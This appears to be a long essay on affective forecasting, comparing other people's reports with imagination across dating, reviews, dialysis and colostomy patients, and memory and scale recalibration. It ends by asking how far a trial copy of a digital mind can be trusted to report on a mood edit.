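| Kidney disease | 6.5 | 5.69 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Kidney disease | 2.5 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 3.83 (first study) |
| Piciloma | 3 | 3.95 | 4.59 | 4.49 |
| Piciloma | 5 | 4.78 | 5.01 | 4.49 |
| Piciloma | 7 | 5.85 | 5.42 | 4.49 |

When respondents had only the report, those who saw a 7 forecast 1.90 points more happiness than those who saw a 3. When they also had the description, the difference was 0.83 points. The reports differed by 4 points, so forecasts shifted by about half of that difference without a description and about a fifth with one. The interaction was only just significant (p = .04), but the figure of one fifth matches the result for kidney disease in the first study.

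### A thousand patients and a longer scale

Respondents might have distrusted an average from only ten people. In the fourth study, Walsh and Ayton raised the sample to 1,000 people and gave no description. The larger sample made no detectable difference. The forecasts for reports of 3, 5 and 7 were 4.01, 5.07 and 5.97, so respondents again gave the report about half weight. With either sample size, only about a quarter of respondents copied the reported average.

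Ignoring the sample size was a smaller mistake than it seems, and smaller than giving the patients' average a weight of only half. Suppose that patients' happiness has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and that a respondent's own guess about their average is typically off by 1.5. If the patients report accurately, she should give an average of ten patients a weight of 89% and an average of 1,000 nearly 100%.

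In their fifth study, Walsh and Ayton tested whether the discounting came from the scale. A careless respondent who means to answer 3 out of 9 has more room to err upwards than downwards, which could make forecasts look less extreme than the reports. They lengthened the scale to 21 points and gave respondents reports of 6, 11 and 16. Respondents forecast 8.19, 11.10 and 13.10, so they still gave the reports about half the weight.

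This test is weaker than it looks, because 6 is proportionally as close to the bottom of a 21-point scale as 3 is to the bottom of a 9-point scale. But a calculation also counts against the explanation. If answers scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and everyone who would have answered below 1 answers 1 instead, the average rises by only about 0.1. The actual forecasts were about one point above 3.

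None of these respondents ever had the illness, so the patients' 6.5 is the right answer in the first study only if the respondents would have reacted as the patients did. That is doubtful, since the respondents' average age was 21 and most people on dialysis are much older. In the other four studies, Walsh and Ayton invented the reports, so there was no right answer.

### When is it reasonable to discount a report?

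Walsh and Ayton suggest that respondents discounted the reports because they thought of themselves as different from other people. The forecasts only partly fit this explanation. Someone who thinks she would cope worse than most people should forecast less happiness than any report she sees describes, but respondents forecast more happiness than the low reports and less than the high ones. Their forecasts look more like a mixture of the report and a vague expectation that a sick person's happiness will be near the middle of the scale.

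People can also discount reports on someone else's behalf. In *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, Barkan (2024) recalls hearing from a drug company's representative about two equally effective treatments for kidney cancer. Patients preferred taking one drug for 30 straight days to taking the other in three ten-day courses with long breaks, because they wanted to get the suffering over with. Their doctors refused to switch, insisting that a month without a break was inhumane. The doctors weren't claiming to be special cases themselves, but they may have trusted their own picture of the treatment more than the patients' reports. They also had reason to be wary of reports that came from the company selling the drug.

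A forecaster has good reason to depart from a report if she can name a difference between herself and the surrogate and say which way it should move her forecast. Someone who has always been unusually cheerful, for example, can reasonably expect to be happier than the average patient. Knowing only that people vary doesn't give a forecaster reason to adjust her forecast up or down, because she is as likely to be above the average as below it. Shen calls it "false uniqueness" when people exaggerate how much their preferences differ from an adviser's. The daters who still preferred a profile after their dates may have made this mistake, or they may only have overrated what a profile could tell them.

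A report can also be wrong, because the surrogate misjudged his feelings or had an unusual day. This is a reason to move the forecast towards what is typical for such events, but not towards what the forecaster imagines, unless her imagination adds information of its own.

It often does. In the invented film example, imagination had an average squared error of 549 and one copied report had 400. If the two errors are unrelated, the best forecast gives the report a weight of

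549/(549 + 400) = 58%

and has a typical error of 15.2 points, compared with 20.0 for the report alone and 23.4 for imagination alone. Even a forecaster who gave the report a weight of only a fifth would miss by 19.2 points, slightly less than if she had copied it.

With an average of ten reports, though, the best weight rises to 71%. Giving that average only a fifth of the weight would produce an error of 19.0 points, while copying it would reduce the error to 14.8. Walsh and Ayton's respondents had averages of at least ten people, so if their situation was similar, they would have done better to ignore the description. Mixing probably helps less than these figures imply, because imagination and a report can both leave out the same thing, such as a headache on the night of the film.

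Film ratings provide some evidence that a person's own forecast adds information. Websites that recommend films predict a member's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes, which *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) describes as surrogation on a large scale. The study compared such predictions with members' own forecasts for films they hadn't seen. The members predicted their ratings more accurately than the site's own system and three other recommenders, and their forecasts added information that the systems lacked. However, the three other recommenders ranked films about as well as the members did.

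This is a serious counterexample to the idea that people should set imagination aside. But people who rate films have usually watched hundreds and can easily check their guesses, whereas hardly anyone has practised predicting how life with kidney disease would feel.

### Reviews of experiences and objects

Online reviews are probably the most common way to get a stranger's report alongside a description. Dai, Chan and Mogilner (2018), in *People Rely Less on Consumer Reviews for Experiential than Material Purchases*, analysed 6.5 million Amazon reviews in 26 product categories. Of the votes on whether a review was helpful, 86% were positive for jewelry but only 59% for films and television programmes. Separate raters had scored each category from 1 (purely material) to 9 (purely experiential). For each additional point on this scale, the share of helpful votes was 3.7 percentage points lower,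 after controlling for factors such as a review's length and star rating.

Votes are an imperfect measure of how much people rely on reviews, since some voters may have already seen the film and disagreed with the reviewer, so Dai and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, students chose between two cooking classes or between two espresso machines, knowing that a few of them would receive their choice. One option in each pair had a five-star review and the other a three-star review. Students chose the better-reviewed espresso machine 79% of the time, but the better-reviewed class only 66% of the time.

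In another experiment, 218 people chose between two ice cream shops or two ice cream machines, then read almost the same lukewarm review of their choice. Of those choosing a machine, 52% switched to the other option, compared with 35% of those choosing a shop. Participants thought the shop review was less informative about objective quality. A final experiment added explicit statements about quality to the reviews, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, people choosing a shop then relied on them nearly as much as people choosing a machine.

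Bastos and Moore's result in *Making Word-of-Mouth Impactful* is compatible with this one, though it seems to be the opposite. In one of their studies, pairs of students talked for two and a half minutes about something one of them had bought. The listeners were keener to find out more when it was an experience (3.64 on a 7-point scale) than when it was an object (2.70). But a friend's story about a concert can make someone want to go to concerts without persuading her that she would like the same band.

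Dai and colleagues didn't measure how much people enjoyed what they chose, so they can't show that relying less on reviews of experiences is a mistake. Relying less on them is sensible if people disagree more about ice cream shops than about ice cream makers.

### A rating with reasons

A written review usually explains the rating, so it could help a reader judge whether the reviewer's reasons apply to her. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) tested this by asking 118 students to forecast, on a 100-point scale, how much they would enjoy several jellybeans. The students saw one earlier taster's rating, written comment, or both, or the average rating of all the tasters. Three weeks later they ate the jellybeans. The earlier tasters had disagreed more about cinnamon than about vanilla.

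| What the forecaster saw | Average error, cinnamon | Average error, vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| One comment | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Rating and comment | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| Average rating | 28.8 | 15.8 |

For cinnamon, adding a comment to the rating reduced the error by more than half. A reader who learns that the taster wanted more heat can adjust for her own dislike of spicy sweets. For vanilla, the comment barely changed the error, and the average rating seemed to work best, although its advantage over a rating with a comment was not significant.

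In another study, by He and Bond, 123 students listened to music clips and rated them. Three weeks later, they were given reviews of the same clips, without being reminded that they had heard them before, and predicted how much they would enjoy each one. Because the students had rated the clips first, the reviews couldn't influence their enjoyment. When the reviewer had rated a clip much as the student had, the predictions of students who saw only the reviewer's rating missed their own earlier ratings by 11.5 points, and those of students who also saw a comment missed by 16.6. When the reviewer had rated it very differently, the errors were 25.6 points without the comment and 20.0 with it.

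A bare rating from a similar reviewer predicts well almost by definition, because He and Bond defined similarity by how close the two ratings of that clip were. A real forecaster can't know beforehand how close they will be. Averaged over similar and dissimilar reviewers, the error was between 18 and 19 points with or without the comment. So comments did move people's predictions away from the rating, as descriptions did in Walsh and Ayton's studies, but the adjustments that improved predictions and those that worsened them roughly cancelled out.

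Students in the jellybean study were more confident in their forecasts when they had a comment, but their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy.

### Patients' accounts

Hospitals and health websites often offer patients' stories instead of a number. Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Experience Narratives to Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors*, asked 366 people about ten common medical events, such as giving blood. People who had been through an event rated how uncomfortable it was, and the others predicted how uncomfortable it would be. Some forecasters first read four accounts by people who had been through the event. Forecasters overestimated the discomfort of six of the ten events. Reading the accounts didn't reduce these errors, and it made predictions worse for two events.

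A year later, the same group chose accounts meant to counter the known error. In *Experience Narratives Targeting the Direction of Bias Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors*, Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2015) report that 196 students overestimated the discomfort of eight of the ten events, and that the selected accounts reduced the error for five of them.

Selecting accounts in this way requires knowing how patients' ratings differ from other people's predictions. A clinic that knows this could just tell patients the average rating. Neither study compared the accounts with an average, so it is unclear whether stories have any effect that an average wouldn't. Stories might be more persuasive, because they can explain how a person on dialysis can be happy. But a clinic could also choose persuasive stories to sell a procedure.

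Stories can also make people feel better informed, whether or not their forecasts improve. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a 2020 review, describes a study by Shaffer and colleagues in which people who saw accounts of patients' experiences were slightly more confident that they could make an informed choice. *How narratives influence colorectal cancer screening decision making and uptake*, a 2019 review, proposes that forecasts improve when someone similar describes how she decided to have the test, including what put her off. The review found only two accounts of this kind, so the evidence is thin.

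Shaffer and colleagues also tested stories about keeping a hand in ice water for up to two minutes, which everyone then did. People expected it to hurt less than it did. In the 2015 study, with 150 students, two stories that described the task as painful eliminated this error. Two stories that described it as painless left the forecasts wrong, but students who read them reported less discomfort from the ice water. Either the stories eased the pain, or they changed how the students rated it.

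## How far can a report of one's own feelings be trusted?

Whether a surrogate's rating matches what he felt depends partly on which question he answers. The comparisons of reports with imagination have so far mostly assumed that the two match.

### Four kinds of report

Suppose the traveller gives four honest reports, each of a different kind. On the island, he rates how he feels at that moment as 60 out of 100. A month after getting home, he remembers the week as an 80. In a survey, he rates his happiness with his life as a whole at 70, which may have little to do with the island. He also tells the woman with the brochure that she should go. This recommendation is the hardest to use as a forecast, because it includes his opinion of what a holiday is for as well as his guess about her tastes.

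In the experiments where one report beat imagination, the daters, the students classified as type C and the prize winners all rated their feelings during the experience or just after it, so they had very little to remember. Walsh and Ayton used patients' general happiness, which is closer to an overall judgement. None of these experiments used a recommendation.

Lambert quotes Gilbert as saying that people are very poor at remembering how happy they were, and that the one question about happiness they get right is how happy they are now. The second claim is hard to check because no instrument measures happiness directly. Researchers treat momentary ratings as the standard mainly because they depend so little on memory.

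### What students remembered of spring break

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students through holidays of 4 to 11 days. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how they would feel. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day to rate how they felt. Four weeks after the holiday, they rated it from memory. About a week later, they said whether they would take the same holiday again, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

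The students predicted and remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feeling than they reported during the trip, and all of these gaps were larger than half a standard deviation. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the neutral stretches of a holiday, both when they predict it and when they remember it. An hour spent waiting for a bus has little effect on a forecast or a memory, but if the computer beeps for a report during that hour, that report counts as much as any other.

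Wirtz and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each measure predicts an outcome when the others are held constant. Only the remembered experience predicted the wish to repeat the trip. The momentary ratings mattered indirectly, since students who enjoyed the trip more at the time also remembered it more fondly. Noise in the momentary ratings can't easily explain why they had no separate effect, because each student's score averaged dozens of them. But the students reported their memories and their wishes only about a week apart, so the same mood, or the same well-rehearsed story about the trip, could have shaped both. Students who wished to repeat the trip also may not have gone on to book one.

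The students' predictions also affected their memories, beyond the effect of what they had felt on the trip. This is a problem for surrogation, because if the traveller and the woman with the brochure share the same idea of a beach holiday, his memory will partly reflect her own expectation, and she will take it for evidence. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that expectation, choice and memory tend to agree, which hides what the experience was like.

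Memory is also a poor record of how long a feeling lasted. Happier Lives Institute describes a study of colonoscopy patients who judged their total pain by the worst moment and the last few minutes. They did not remember longer procedures as more painful. A woman who wants to know how the week will feel should ask for ratings made during someone's week. If she cares more about how she will remember it, the traveller's 80 is the better guide.

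### Dialysis patients' moods

Seriously ill patients are the hardest test of self-report, because they often rate their wellbeing far higher than healthy people think possible. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people on dialysis with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, most of them carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random time in every 90 minutes of the day. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). At the end of the week, they estimated their mood over those days from memory and imagined some other lives.

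| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary ratings over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference of 0.13 between the groups' momentary ratings was not significant (p = .16). With 49 pairs, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.3 points, so the patients may have been somewhat less happy. But the healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point, from 0.67 in a typical week to −0.38. They expected to feel more bad than good, so they got even the valence wrong, which people seldom do.

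The patients remembered their week accurately on average, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than they had rated it during the week. So memory doesn't always exaggerate how good things were, and ill people don't always remember less accurately than healthy people. Accuracy may depend on the feeling. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) reports that dialysis patients' retrospective ratings may overstate how tired they feel from moment to moment.

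The patients went wrong when they imagined never having been ill. They rated that life at 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. A patient can therefore report accurately how she feels on dialysis but misjudge how much worse it has made her feel, because that requires a comparison with a life she isn't living. If a forecaster asks her "How much worse is it?" rather than "How do you feel?", her answer will be partly a report and partly imagined.

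### Good moods and costly choices

In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes colostomy patients whose moods were similar to other people's. Researchers asked these patients to imagine having ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%. In an older study, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining lives.

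It seems strange to give up so much to escape a condition that hardly affects one's mood. One possible explanation is that the patients' moods are worse than they admit, perhaps because they want to put on a brave face for the people who care for them. Loewenstein and Ubel report a test of this in which Parkinson's patients answered a telephone survey about their satisfaction with life. Half believed the call came from their own clinic, and half believed it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported equally high satisfaction. This rules out the possibility that patients put on a brave face only for their clinic, but they may do so for everyone.

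Another explanation is that the choice is mistaken. A patient who gives up 18 months for a normal bowel is predicting how much better she would feel, and the dialysis patients' 1.16 suggests that such predictions tend to be too high. Happier Lives Institute cites kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but it rose by 15.

Loewenstein and Ubel prefer a third explanation, that people care about more than mood. A person on dialysis may be cheerful and still mind that he can't travel freely. Reminding people how well they adapt had made forecasts of life with a disability less gloomy, but in one study it had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. In another study, most people would give up some healthy life for a better final month, and the median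 amount they would give up to improve everything about that month was 8.3 months. Nobody would make that trade just to maximize the total of good moments.

People choosing between ordinary options show a milder version of the same pattern. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked whether people would choose what they think would make them happiest. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* reports, from surveys on the same question, that people usually would, with systematic exceptions. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain the choices even after accounting for predicted happiness.

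More than one of these explanations could be true, and the third fits the evidence best for people who are only imagining a disability. For patients themselves, nobody has shown how much of the 18 months reflects a forecasting error and how much reflects a considered preference for a working bowel. Either way, a patient can rate her mood as good and still be willing to sacrifice a lot to escape her condition, so neither answer can be inferred from the other.

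Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. These former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as members of the public who had never had one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* puts the gap between former and current bowel cancer patients at 0.20, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. On the ten-year question, that gap equals two years of life.

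Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied more on a theory about how bad a colostomy must have been than on memory. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes a similar mistake in two studies of spinal surgery, where patients a year later recalled their earlier symptoms as worse than they had reported before the operation. But former colostomy patients also know how it feels to get normal function back, which current patients can only imagine or dimly recall. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether the former patients had forgotten or had learned something.

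### Does a 7 still mean 7?

The patients' mood ratings could also be high because of scale recalibration. A small model shows how a change in what the numbers mean could hide a loss. Let *f* be how a person feels on some fixed underlying scale, and let *W* and *B* be the worst and best states she can conceive of. If she treats these as the ends of a 0 to 10 scale, her rating is

*r* = 10(*f* − *W*)/(*B* − *W*).

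Before her illness she feels 70, and her limits are 0 and 100, so she reports 7. The illness lowers her feeling to 55. But she has also learned from a month in intensive care that life can be much worse than she thought, so her lower limit, *W*, falls to −50. Her rating is still 7 (10 × 105/150), and an outsider would conclude that she had fully adapted.

Adaptation, by contrast, changes the feeling itself. In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a disabled woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits. Her happiness may really rise. Health researchers often use the term "response shift" both for her case and for that of someone who has only changed what they mean by a rating of 70, which makes it easy to dismiss real adaptation as an artefact.

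Lacey and colleagues designed a test that separates the two. If a patient's whole scale has shifted, she should rate everything higher, not only her own disease. In the model above, a hateful boss she used to rate 4 would now get a 6, and her disease would keep its place in the order. The researchers asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 circumstances, which ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down and included lung disease and diabetes.

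Patients rated their own disease higher than people without it did. The gap, estimated from the published test statistics, was roughly 3 points out of 100 for lung disease and 10 for diabetes. Patients also ranked their own disease higher relative to the other circumstances on the list. The average rating of the whole list was the same for lung patients, diabetes patients and people with neither disease, and lung patients rated diabetes no differently from people with neither. A general shift in how patients used the scale would not predict any of these results.

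The test doesn't fully rule out a double standard, though. A woman with diabetes might rate it by the standard "for someone with diabetes" and everything else by the ordinary standard. Her own disease would then rank higher even though it felt no better. Participants saw their whole list in order and could change it, which makes this harder to do, but people do use private standards when they rate themselves. Lacey and colleagues cite a study in which older people rated their health higher on a scale that ended in perfect health for someone their age than on one that ended in perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the scale ended in just "perfect health", they seemed to assume it meant for someone their age.

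The same survey shows that adaptation was incomplete. People with neither disease rated their own quality of life at 82.7, compared with 78.5 for diabetes patients and 73.0 for lung patients. But they estimated quality of life with diabetes at 63.6 and with the lung condition at 54.4. They imagined losses of about 19 and 28 points, while the patients' own ratings were about 4 and 10 points below those of people with neither disease.

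Another test is to have people rate their past again by today's standards. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the trouble with this through an invented prostate patient called Bill. Six months ago he rated his health at 3 out of 10. Today he rates it at 5, but he now rates his health six months ago at 9. The ratings he made at the time show a 2-point improvement, while his present comparison shows a 4-point decline. Perhaps he has learned how bad symptoms can get and changed his standard, but when his doctor reads out the old notes, Bill realizes he had also forgotten how anxious he was.

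This ambiguity affects recent work on whole countries. Average happiness in the United States has stayed fairly flat for decades while incomes have grown. In a 2024 presentation, Prati and Senik say this could mean that people's standards rise with their incomes, so they are no happier, or that they are happier but a rating of 7 now stands for more happiness than it used to. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), they estimate the shift by combining people's current ratings with their ratings of the past. After this correction, they find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. They use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as before the war. The Ukrainian case is more worrying for patients' ratings, because the unchanged number would hide a loss.

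The correction depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik have shown can be unreliable. In earlier work described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, they compared ten years of life satisfaction ratings from 11,056 Germans with the line graph that each person later picked to represent those years. Current feelings influenced the memories, and Prati and Senik spoke of "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better". Under their later method, a happy person who wrongly remembers a gloomy past would look like someone whose scale had stretched.

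Recalibration is therefore probably real, but unlikely to explain most of the gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's forecasts. The points on the dialysis study's scale had names, so for recalibration to account for the whole difference between the forecast of −0.38 and the patients' rating of 0.70, patients whose average mood was on the unpleasant side of neutral would have to be calling it nearly "slightly pleasant". Recalibration could more easily hide a loss of a few tenths of a point, which Riis and colleagues can't rule out. Patients also don't always describe their condition more favourably than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain valued their condition lower than people without pain did.

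### When to ask, and who answers

A rating given soon after an operation can miss how the patient will feel months later. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) surveyed patients one week, one month and six months after they left hospital following a colostomy or a similar operation. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), patients whose operation was permanent averaged 5.57 after a week and 6.89 after six months.

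Patients whose operation might be reversed started at 5.80 and were at 5.29 after six months, with no sign of adaptation. Both groups had the same disability and similar symptoms. Smith and colleagues think that people who expect their situation to improve put off coming to terms with it. If so, someone who is in a state temporarily can't reliably report what it is like to live in it permanently, however long she waits before reporting.

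How long to wait before relying on a report depends on the condition. According to *Time after ostomy surgery and type of treatment*, bowel cancer patients' quality of life had improved in several respects three to five months after a colostomy and remained better at six to eight months. Patients who had also had chemoradiotherapy did worse in some respects later on, such as nausea, so even a report from the fourth month can miss later problems.

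The drawback of waiting is that people drop out. Of the 30 permanent patients in *Happily Hopeless*, only 19 answered both the first survey and the last. Some patients in the study had died or become too ill to take part. The 19 started at 5.32, slightly below the full group's average, so the rise was not simply due to unhappier patients leaving. But nobody knows how the other 11 would have felt after six months. If they had averaged 4.89, two points below those who stayed, the true average would have been about 6.2, and the gain would have shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.6.

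Riis and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether the patients in their study were typical. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to join, and the miserable ones might well have refused. The researchers therefore gave a one-question survey to patients who had declined. The 99 who answered put their typical mood at 0.74, almost the same as the participants' 0.70. Patients who started the study but didn't finish it averaged 0.69 on the ratings they did give. These checks don't cover patients with dementia, whom the researchers excluded, or those who had died. *Persisting Deficits in Health-Related Quality of Life of Colorectal Cancer Survivors*, a survey of people 14 to 24 years after bowel cancer, had a response rate of 55%, and those who answered differed from those who did not.

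Someone who hears from a single surrogate can't run such checks, but she can ask how he came to be talking to her. For example, a hospital probably doesn't choose at random when it introduces a nervous patient to someone who has had the operation.

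## What is a trial copy's report on a mood edit worth?

Suppose an original rates each day from 0 to 100 in the evening, and its ratings average 60. It is considering an edit that would lift its usual mood, and it gives the edit to a trial copy first. Over the next month, the copy's ratings average 85. Nobody has run such a trial, so we have to rely on research on people instead.

The original can probably predict that the edit will feel good, but it needs the copy's report to learn how big the improvement is and whether it lasts.

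### How the copy compares with a human surrogate

Another person's report is most useful when that person reacts as the forecaster would, has been through the same event, reports promptly, has had time to adapt and lives in similar surroundings. A trial copy meets some of these conditions better than any human could, but a stranger who had lived with the edit for five years might meet the others better.

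The copy's great advantage is that it reacts like the original, so the original can assume a high *k* instead of estimating it from shared ratings. If *σ* is 20 points and *k* is 0.98, the typical error of the copy's report is √(2 × 20² × 0.02), or 4 points, compared with 28 for a random stranger's.

Even so, *k* would be slightly below 1, because the two minds have different experiences from the moment they separate. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are software models of particular human brains. He thinks ems could get a good picture of their own futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. He also expects groups of copies to offer their members life coaching based on statistics from similar copies. But he thinks this would be less useful where teams of ems had developed their own cultures,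 as he expects newly copied teams to do quickly.

The event is also the same, because the original would receive the same edit as the copy. An original that only imagines "a better mood" might picture excitement when the edit produces calm. The copy also rates each day that evening, so it has little to remember.

A month may be too short, though. Patients with a permanent colostomy were still becoming happier between one week and six months after leaving hospital, and a lift in mood could fade just as slowly. The average of 85 could hide such a decline. For example, weekly averages of 92, 88, 82 and 78 also come to 85, but they suggest that the original's mood would eventually fall below 78. The original should therefore ask for the daily ratings.

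The copy might also react differently because it knows it is in a trial. Colostomy patients who expected a reversal showed no sign of adapting, and a copy that expects someone to remove the edit may not settle into its new mood either. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, suggests that a copy might cooperate with an experiment because it shares the original's goal, or in exchange for a pleasant retirement. The original could judge how likely the copy is to cooperate by examining its own attitude beforehand. But looking forward to retirement may itself improve the copy's month.

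A trial copy's surroundings are hard to match to the original's. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a copied lawyer whose original keeps everything that only one of them can have, such as a spouse or a job, while the copy starts from scratch. A trial copy in that position would be rating a lonely month along with the edit. A simulation could provide a job and a home, but in a later book Hanson expects intelligent simulated characters to be too expensive in most cases, so the copy might still have no convincing spouse.

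Speeding up the copy to give it more time could make its surroundings less like the original's. The essay on Cold Takes proposes a copy that tries meditation for several years, possibly at high speed, so that the original can take up meditation if it likes the results. A copy running twelve times as fast could live with a mood edit for a year while the original waited a month. But Hanson points out that the rest of the world seems sluggish to a fast mind. The copy couldn't spend an ordinary evening with friends who run at normal speed. The original may have to choose between a report on a month of its ordinary life and a report on a year of a rather strange life.

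### An error that both minds share

The typical error of 4 points assumes that the copy reports its feelings accurately. Let *s* be how good the copy's days really are, on the scale the original used when it rated its own days 60, and let *d* be the amount by which the edit inflates a rating. The copy reports *r* = *s* + *d*. If the original then adopts the edit, its days will really be worth *e*, but it will rate them *e* + *d*. The difference between the two ratings is

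(*s* + *d*) − (*e* + *d*) = *s* − *e*,

so *d* disappears. The error in the forecast, however, is

*r* − *e* = (*s* − *e*) + *d*.

For example, the copy's days might really be worth 75 and the original's 74, while the edit adds 10 points to every rating. The copy reports 85, and the original later reports 84. The copy's forecast is 11 points above the true value of the original's days, but it appears to be only 1 point off because the original's rating is inflated too. The more alike the two minds are, the more closely their ratings will agree, whether or not the ratings are right.

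Asking more copies would hardly help. If *d* is typically about 10 points and unrelated to the other errors, one copy's report has a typical error of 10.8 points. Averaging the reports of ten copies with the same edit reduces it only to 10.4, because all ten inflate their ratings in the same way.

The dating experiment would have missed an error both women shared too, since it compared one woman's rating with another's. But a five-minute date is unlikely to change how a woman judges a conversation, whereas a mood edit may change the judgment behind the copy's rating. This is the main reason not to treat the copy as just a very good human surrogate.

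The inflation would have to be very large to make the report worse than imagination. In the invented film example, imagination had a typical error of 23.4 points. If the original were equally bad at imagining life after the edit, the copy's report would be the better guide until *d* reached about 23 points, nearly the whole rise from 60 to 85. An original with a good imagination has less to gain from the report. It also imagines with the old scale and judgement, so *d* doesn't affect its forecast.

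### Three ways to read the 85

The inflation could come from a change in the scale or from a change in judgement. Suppose the copy spends an hour waiting for a colleague who is late. The original would have rated the hour 40, and the copy rates it 65. There are three possible explanations:

- Better feeling. The copy was less irritated than the original would have been, so the edit did what it was meant to do.
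- Changed scale. The copy was just as irritated, but it now uses 65 for a feeling it used to call 40.
- Rosier judgement. The copy was just as irritated at the time, but in the evening it thinks mostly of the pleasant conversation that followed, and decides that the hour wasn't bad.

All three could contribute to the 85. The scale could also shift the other way, because a copy used to good days may expect more of a day before rating it 85. Then *d* would be negative, and the true improvement would be more than 25 points.

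Having the copy rate its mood at random moments, as the dialysis patients did, would help to distinguish feeling better from judging its life more favourably, because such ratings rely little on memory. They wouldn't reveal a change in how the copy uses the rating scale. An original might also welcome a more favourable view of its life as a benefit in itself, but whether it should is a question about its values as much as its mood.

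### Does a good mood make life look better?

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, 1983) is the classic test of whether a passing mood changes how people rate their lives. In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, which put them in a good or bad mood. In the other, interviewers questioned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood rated their lives as happier and more satisfying. When the experimenters gave people in a bad mood an irrelevant cause to blame, such as the weather, the mood stopped lowering their ratings. People in a good mood didn't make a similar correction.

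If the copy is like the participants behind that last result, it won't allow for its good mood when it rates its life, even though it knows that an edit caused the mood. Its rating would then be a less reliable guide for the original. But the samples were small, and later research casts doubt on the size of the mood effect itself. Yap, Anusic and Wortman (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, reported nine further tests with larger samples and found only weak effects.

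Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, makes a different criticism. Putting people in a mood and then asking about their lives can show that people may use their mood to answer, but not that they do so in an ordinary survey, where nobody has just made them think about a sad event. They may instead already have an opinion. A review chapter, *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, describes people's ideas of their own happiness as fairly stable and somewhat resistant to such prompting.

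These findings make it less likely that rosier judgement explains most of the copy's 85, but the moods studied were mild and brief. A mood edit lasts, and may be much stronger. If a tenth of any lift in mood carries over into how people judge their lives, an experiment with a 5-point lift would have to detect an effect of half a point, and would probably fail. With a 25-point lift, the effect would be 2.5 points, which the original could tolerate.

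Stable opinions could even make the copy's report too low. The copy remembers thinking of its life as about a 60. If someone asks how satisfied it is with its life as a whole, it may repeat that old opinion for some time after its days have improved. Questions about particular days or moments are safer, and with those the original wants to know about the copy's mood.

### Turning the current up and down

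The closest thing to a mood edit in people is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current into part of the brain. A doctor can change the current and ask the patient what changed. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10.

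| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The man gave these ratings in one session, so he had little time to change what he meant by a number. At 5 volts he felt ecstatic and almost out of control, but his anxiety also rose sharply, so the ratings don't seem to reflect a general tendency to see everything more favourably. A trial copy's report would be more believable if it too included something unfavourable.

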